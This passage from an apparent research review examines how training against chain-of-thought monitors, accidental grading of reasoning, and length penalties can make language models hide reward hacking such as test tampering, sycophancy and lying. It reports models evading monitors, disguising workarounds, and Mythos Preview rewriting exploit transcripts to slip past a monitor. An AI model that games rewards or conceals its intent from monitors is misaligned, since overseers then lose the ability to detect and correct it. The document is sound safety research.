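R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. These are the results for one training setup, measured on problems that the model had not seen:

| Strength λ | Reward for an exploit scored 1 | Passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 82% | 8% |
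| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27% |

With λ at 0.5, the penalty had almost no effect on cheating, and an exploit that the classifier fully recognised still earned more reward than an honest failure with a score of 0, which earns none. Across all the setups with λ at 2 or 10, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%.

Jiang and colleagues also used a text-based detector, which looked only at which words appeared in the files, as the penalty. Its AUROC on the model's passing solutions soon fell from 0.96 to 0.14, meaning it usually scored cheating as less suspicious than honest work. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. The activation classifier, which was not part of that run's reward, flagged 96% of the returning exploits.

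These results don't show that penalties must use internal states, because a third detector, based on structural features of the code and tests, stayed accurate for the 240 steps of its run and kept cheating to about 1%. The runs were also short, at 120 to 360 steps, and the prompts included an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". Under the strong penalties, 27–32% of attempts were "honest", but only 16–17% were honest and also passed a set of hidden tests.

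### The same reading from honest and cheating runs

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a developer can learn little from the penalised score itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a solution as an exploit if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. Without a penalty, exploits made up 98% of the answers at the end of training.

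Two of Zhou and Tao's monitors work much like TRACE, but they check whether the model's early answers match its final answer rather than whether those early answers earn the reward. One cuts off the reasoning at five points and the other at one. On answers from an unpenalised model, their AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.73, so they could partly distinguish exploits from other answers. Zhou and Tao then used each monitor as a penalty in three runs that differed only in the random seed.

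| Monitor | Median score at the end, all three runs | Exploits, first run | Exploits, second run | Exploits, third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cut-off points | 0 | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| One cut-off point | 0 | 93% | 13% | 9% |

The median score was 0 in all six runs, while the exploit rate ranged from 9% to 94%. The average score didn't track the exploit rate either. Among the three runs with a single cut-off point, the average was lowest, at 0.02, in the run with the highest exploit rate, and was 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two.

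A third monitor, a probe on the model's activations, gave readings near zero from the first recorded step, yet all three runs that used it ended with exploit rates of 95–97%. The readings were low because of a setup error. Zhou and Tao had tested the probe at the end of the model's code, but in training it read a later position, where it gave almost everything the same score. A developer who looked only at the readings could have thought the training had worked immediately.

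Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often a penalty fails, and Zhou and Tao deliberately used settings that let the model move far from its starting point. Their monitors also measure how early the model settles on an answer, rather than checking the text for signs of cheating. Still, the experiment produced several pairs of runs with the same monitor reading and very different behaviour, and one pair would have been enough to show that this can happen. The hidden tests revealed the difference, so a developer who trains against a monitor needs some check on behaviour that is not part of the reward.

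### Getting the visibility back

A model that has learned to hide its exploits may not hide them permanently. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) followed up their earlier work in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained against a monitor. The model exploited a coding task in 86% of its answers, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the exploits.

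They then trained it further with a reward for reasoning that is informative about the answer. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and answer. The reward compares how likely an answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all the reasoning sampled for that prompt:

reward = log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability over all the reasoning)

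They divide this by the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.275, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to satisfy.

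One version used this reward alone. The full version also limited how far the model could change the answers it gives after a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

| Model | Exploits | Correct solutions | Monitor's recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training against the monitor | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Further training, reward alone | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |
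| Further training, full version | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% |

With the full version, unnoticed exploits fell from about 85 per 100 answers to about 17. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, because unnoticed exploits would have fallen to 26 per 100 even if the monitor had caught the same share of exploits as before. With the reward alone, they fell to about 5 per 100, but around two thirds of that model's answers neither solved the problem nor exploited the tests.

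A recall of 37% is far below what monitors achieve on test tampering by models that nobody has penalised. More informative reasoning also will not necessarily reveal what a monitor is looking for. Anwar and colleagues prove in the earlier paper that reasoning can help predict an answer without helping predict whether the answer is an exploit.

### Which exploits have the most visibility to lose

When a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, recall can fall furthest for the exploits the monitor initially catches most often. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, test tampering went from almost always visible in the reasoning to almost never visible. The biased verdicts in Yan and Hewitt's judging task were nearly invisible from the start, so a penalty could hardly have made them harder to see.

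Such a penalty would have done little to reduce biased verdicts either. A biased verdict earned 0.4 more reward than an even split, so if a monitor flags 2% of biased verdicts, the penalty would have to be 20 points to cancel that advantage on average. If the monitor also flags 2% of fair verdicts, they would lose just as much, and the advantage would remain. A penalty can change behaviour only where the monitor can distinguish the exploit, and in those cases training could also remove the evidence the monitor relies on.

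However, two exploits that are equally visible at first may become hidden at different rates. Baker and colleagues suggest that elaborate exploits may be much harder to hide because they take explicit planning, but did not test this. If they are right, a penalty would mostly hide simple tampering, while elaborate tampering would either stay visible or become less common.

Monitoring studies find test tampering easier to detect than sycophancy, but this may therefore depend on developers not penalising the reasoning. After enough training against a monitor, both could be almost invisible in the reasoning, and the remaining difference would be that an edited test still shows up in the agent's actions.

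### Has anyone tried this with sycophancy or length?

No published experiment appears to have penalised a model for reasoning that a monitor flags as sycophantic or padded and then measured whether the behaviour continued without the monitor detecting it, though several come close.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied lying in a setup based on human preferences. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The assistant can admit this or deny it. The researchers assumed that annotators would prefer a lie unless a detector exposed it, so they valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1. The detector, a probe on the model's activations, influenced only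 the preference labels. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on those labels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against it.

The outcome depended heavily on the detector's recall. With a recall of 95%, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. With a recall of 57%, it lied in 93%. This is more than the average rewards would suggest. If the detector caught every kind of lie equally often, with recall r, lying would earn:

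2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

The expected reward for lying is below 1, the reward for telling the truth, whenever the detector's recall is above one third. The model still lied when recall was 57%, so its lies were probably ones the detector tended to miss.

A strong penalty for moving away from the original model made honesty more likely, and kept a model honest even when the detector's recall was only about 70%. Training on a fixed set of labelled answers, without letting the model try out its own, also helped. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall.

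These results show that a detector can either reduce a reward model exploit or cause it to go undetected. But the lies contradicted facts in the prompt, which makes them easier to label than flattery. The detector also read activations, so we can't infer from these results what would happen to written reasoning. Cundy and Gleave also mention that Papadatos and Freedman earlier used a sycophancy probe to help choose the best of several sampled answers. This reduced sycophancy, but choosing among answers puts less optimization pressure on the probe than training a model against it.

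The detector that Beigi and colleagues used to shorten padded answers reduced the reward during training, but it read the reward model's activations, and the model in training wrote no separate reasoning that could have become less revealing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how visible sycophancy was in the reasoning after training, but the pressure in their experiment was on the length of the reasoning and did not come from a monitor's verdict.

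Researchers could run the missing test with planted cues, even though nobody can label the individual answers. Suppose a planted user opinion raises the model's rate of agreement from 25% to 85%, and a monitor flags most of the influenced answers. Researchers could then train the model with a penalty for flagged reasoning and repeat the measurement. If the flags stopped, the penalty would have reduced the sycophancy if agreement fell back to about 25%, but only hidden it if agreement stayed at 85%. For padding, they could compare the length and quality of the answers with those from an unpenalised run.

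## Can reasoning become less revealing without a deliberate penalty?

OpenAI and Anthropic both try not to score their models' reasoning during training, but both have accidentally scored some of it. Other parts of ordinary training can also make reasoning less revealing, even when no grader reads it.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models that grade its training episodes (single attempts at a task) had been able to read the reasoning of the models in training. This affected several released models. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to scan its past training for exposed reasoning.

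Anthropic had reported a larger exposure in April, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error let the code that calculates rewards read the reasoning in about 8% of episodes. Anthropic said these episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

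A grader can affect a model's reasoning even if nobody has told it to look for misbehaviour. Suppose a model writes two equally flattering replies to a poor business plan. Its reasoning before the first reply mentions that the user would enjoy praise, while its reasoning before the second only lists the plan's strengths. A grader that reads only the replies will score them the same. A grader that also reads the reasoning may score the first lower because it seems insincere, so the model can get a higher score by writing reasoning that seems sincere.

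In the earlier toy model of drift, one in every 20 agreeing answers included an admission, and training didn't change this because the admission had no effect on the reward. Suppose the grader can now see the admission and scores those answers 0.1 lower. With β at 0.05, the odds of an admission fall by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. Only about one agreeing answer in 140 would then include one, while silent agreement would receive the same reward as before.

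Accidental grading of reasoning probably affects attempts to please a grader more than verifier exploits. A program that only runs tests gives the same verdict whatever the reasoning contains. Anthropic says that preference models received the reasoning in some cases, and their scores could have depended on it. But language models sometimes grade coding work too, and one might well give a lower score to an agent whose reasoning included a plan to skip the tests.

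The larger errors should have been easy to find. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests checking 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none would be 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would probably have missed an earlier error in training Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. For such cases, Redwood suggests automatically altering only the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes.

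In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of pressure, citing how openly those models described their intent to misbehave. OpenAI's disclosure came afterwards, so candid reasoning is weak evidence that no grader has read it.

### How much damage the exposure did

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Its graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' scores on its monitorability suite stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it put pressure on the reasoning for various amounts of training, and the properties it measured did not change. All but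 one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

Redwood reviewed a draft of the disclosure and mostly agreed with it. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about deploying the models.

Part of the remaining concern is that OpenAI's comparison may be too imprecise to detect a small effect. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it and had slightly different prompts. Redwood points out that the two graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of answers, in which case the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

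A small effect could still matter if it always applied to the same kind of remark. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the episodes the affected grader scored, and a grader that marks down only those episodes. They would make up 15 in every million episodes overall (the review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning its goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things.

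Whether so few episodes could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and seeing the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the model was in effect trained on its reasoning for 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI's experiments gave reassuring results for the properties it measured, but a rare kind of remark might disappear faster than those properties change.

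The same uncertainty applies to reward model exploits. OpenAI's suite includes impossible coding tasks and planted opinions, so it would probably detect it if models became broadly less open about tampering or sycophancy. But none of its published evaluations measures how often a model says in its reasoning, during an ordinary chat, that a rater would like a certain answer.

Anthropic has published less evidence, and says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. When it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model performed just as well. The result suggests that the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. But the test doesn't show whether the reasoning left anything out, because a paraphrase would leave out the same things.

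### When training on answers changes the reasoning

Training can change a model's reasoning even if no grader sees it, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. If graders mark down replies that sound calculating, the model may stop sounding calculating in its reasoning too. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work that observed this kind of spillover, but they did not test for it.

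Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and that spillover contributes more to this difference than the accidental grading does. In Redwood's post on Anthropic, he writes that Anthropic's models don't seem to distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer, and sometimes think in the answer. No published experiment appears to have measured how much of the difference comes from spillover.

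Greenblatt expects pressure on reasoning to change mainly what a model writes down when it doesn't need to, without making it much better at thinking silently. If so, a model would still need to write out an elaborate plan to replace a software library, but it could leave out a remark about what the user wants to hear. Spillover may also affect reward model exploits more than verifier exploits, because reward models and LLM judges score how an answer reads, whereas the wording doesn't affect a test suite's result. But most models train on both kinds of reward, and a habit learned from chat could carry over to coding. Nobody seems to have compared how spillover affects the two kinds of exploit.

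Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Redwood warns that a new model could learn unrevealing reasoning from this text, even if no grader read the new model's own reasoning. Filtering the text can make this worse. Suppose 100 transcripts contain an exploit, and the exploit is mentioned in the reasoning of 70. A filter that finds only those 70 will leave the new model to imitate the 30 with unrevealing reasoning. Anthropic says it used filters with access to the reasoning to screen some of the older models' transcripts used to train Mythos Preview, but does not say in the report what the filters removed. It is therefore unknown whether the filtering affected verifier exploits or reward model exploits more.

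### Pressure to reason briefly

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers often reward models for keeping it short. One of the methods that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested gives each correct answer a bonus or penalty that depends on the other answers to the same problem:

bonus = β × (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest))

Here β sets the strength of the length penalty. If the shortest answer, including its reasoning, has 400 tokens and the longest has 1,200, a correct answer gains 0.5β at 400 tokens and loses 0.5β at 1,200. A 20-token sentence admitting that the user's opinion mattered would lower the reward by 0.025β, as would any other 20 tokens. But as Guan and colleagues point out, the penalty encourages a model to drop whatever it doesn't need to reach its answer.

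In the sycophancy tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the admissions mostly persisted under this pressure, but less often on the medical questions with a planted hint. When Qwen3-8B's answer matched the hint, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the hint in 6% of cases before training and 40% after training with the strictest length target.

The loss of monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Olmo3-7B with the strictest target still wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with a fixed cap, but its g-mean² was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. So no single minimum length is safe for every model.

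Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from penalizing word count. Some models in the second study learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, probably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. A monitor that reads Chinese could still follow their reasoning.

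The effect on test tampering is unclear because Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test coding agents. A length penalty could easily remove any mention of a one-line edit from the reasoning, but if an agent has to write out a plan to carry out a complicated exploit, removing the plan would also prevent the exploit. Some of the damage may be reversible. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded informative reasoning, monitorability improved both in a model that had learned to compress its reasoning and in the one trained against a monitor.

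### Repairing only the exploits that monitors find

Anthropic monitors its training episodes but says it doesn't use the monitor's verdicts as a reward. When the monitor reveals an exploit, staff look for the flaw in the task and patch it. This is safer than penalising flagged answers, because a patch stops the exploit from earning reward even in episodes the monitor missed. But staff can patch only the flaws they know about, and Redwood warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may favour the kinds they miss.

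Suppose 60 tasks let a model tamper with the tests, and another 40 let it talk a judge into accepting a wrong answer. Monitoring reveals 90% of the first kind of flaw and 30% of the second. After developers fix the flaws that monitoring revealed, 6 tasks still allow tampering and 28 still have a judge that can be fooled. Tampering has fallen from 60% of the flaws to 18%, so most of the flaws the next model encounters in training will be of the kind that monitoring usually misses. A larger share of the remaining exploitation is then hard to see, even though no model has learned to hide anything.

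Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on a set of realistic exploits. It caught about 90% of them often enough to have raised a severe issue during training. The exploits that it did not catch reliably included:

- doing only the part of a task that would be graded, or picking out tasks that offered free points
- stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it
- trying to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor described as inefficient

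The first exploits gaps in a check without tampering with it, and the second exploits a judge. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that selective repair removes conspicuous tampering first and leaves in place subtler verifier exploits and attempts to please a grader.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of exploits that the monitor reliably caught, so that the monitor would be less likely to notice them. A single rewrite never brought an exploit below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it brought about 40% of the exploits below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh, since the company doesn't train models against the monitor. Repairs apply a much weaker form of the same selection, because only the exploits left unrepaired can still earn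 reward when the next model trains.

### Monitorability over large training runs

If these pressures were strong, monitorability should fall over a long training run. Guan and colleagues tracked it in early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, the average score rose at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. The score mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. In the o3 run, it fell on two sets of science and mathematics questions with planted hints, probably because the model came to reason less about them.

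Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability, but they stress that they studied only two runs. They argue that when training doesn't score the content of the reasoning, a model gains nothing by leaving an exploit out of it, and may benefit from discussing the exploit if this helps to earn reward. However, they expect length penalties to eventually remove unnecessary information from the reasoning, and don't know how much training this would take.

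Models also seemed to have little ability to disguise their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, at most 15.4% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, an increase OpenAI had not seen in earlier models.

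OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture do not explain Astra's increased control over its reasoning. So monitorability can apparently fall without a deliberate or accidental penalty on the reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the system card, but it had found that this control rose together with Astra's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

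*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November study at OpenAI by Pachocki and colleagues (2026), examined how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models did better without written reasoning when their base model was better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

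This trend probably matters more for elaborate test tampering than for flattery, which has less of a written plan to lose.

Astra's results on tampering are mixed so far. Most of its overall decline in monitorability came from writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra was nearly as easy to monitor as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of the same length. When the reasoning was shorter, Astra was still harder to monitor, partly because it tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint.

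The gap persisted at longer lengths in a test that adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. Astra's answers shifted towards the patient's opinion, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for those answers. This resembles sycophancy, although the patient in this test is always right. Astra's final answers credited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of these admissions. The gap also persisted in tests of destructive actions, so it isn't specific to deferring to a user.
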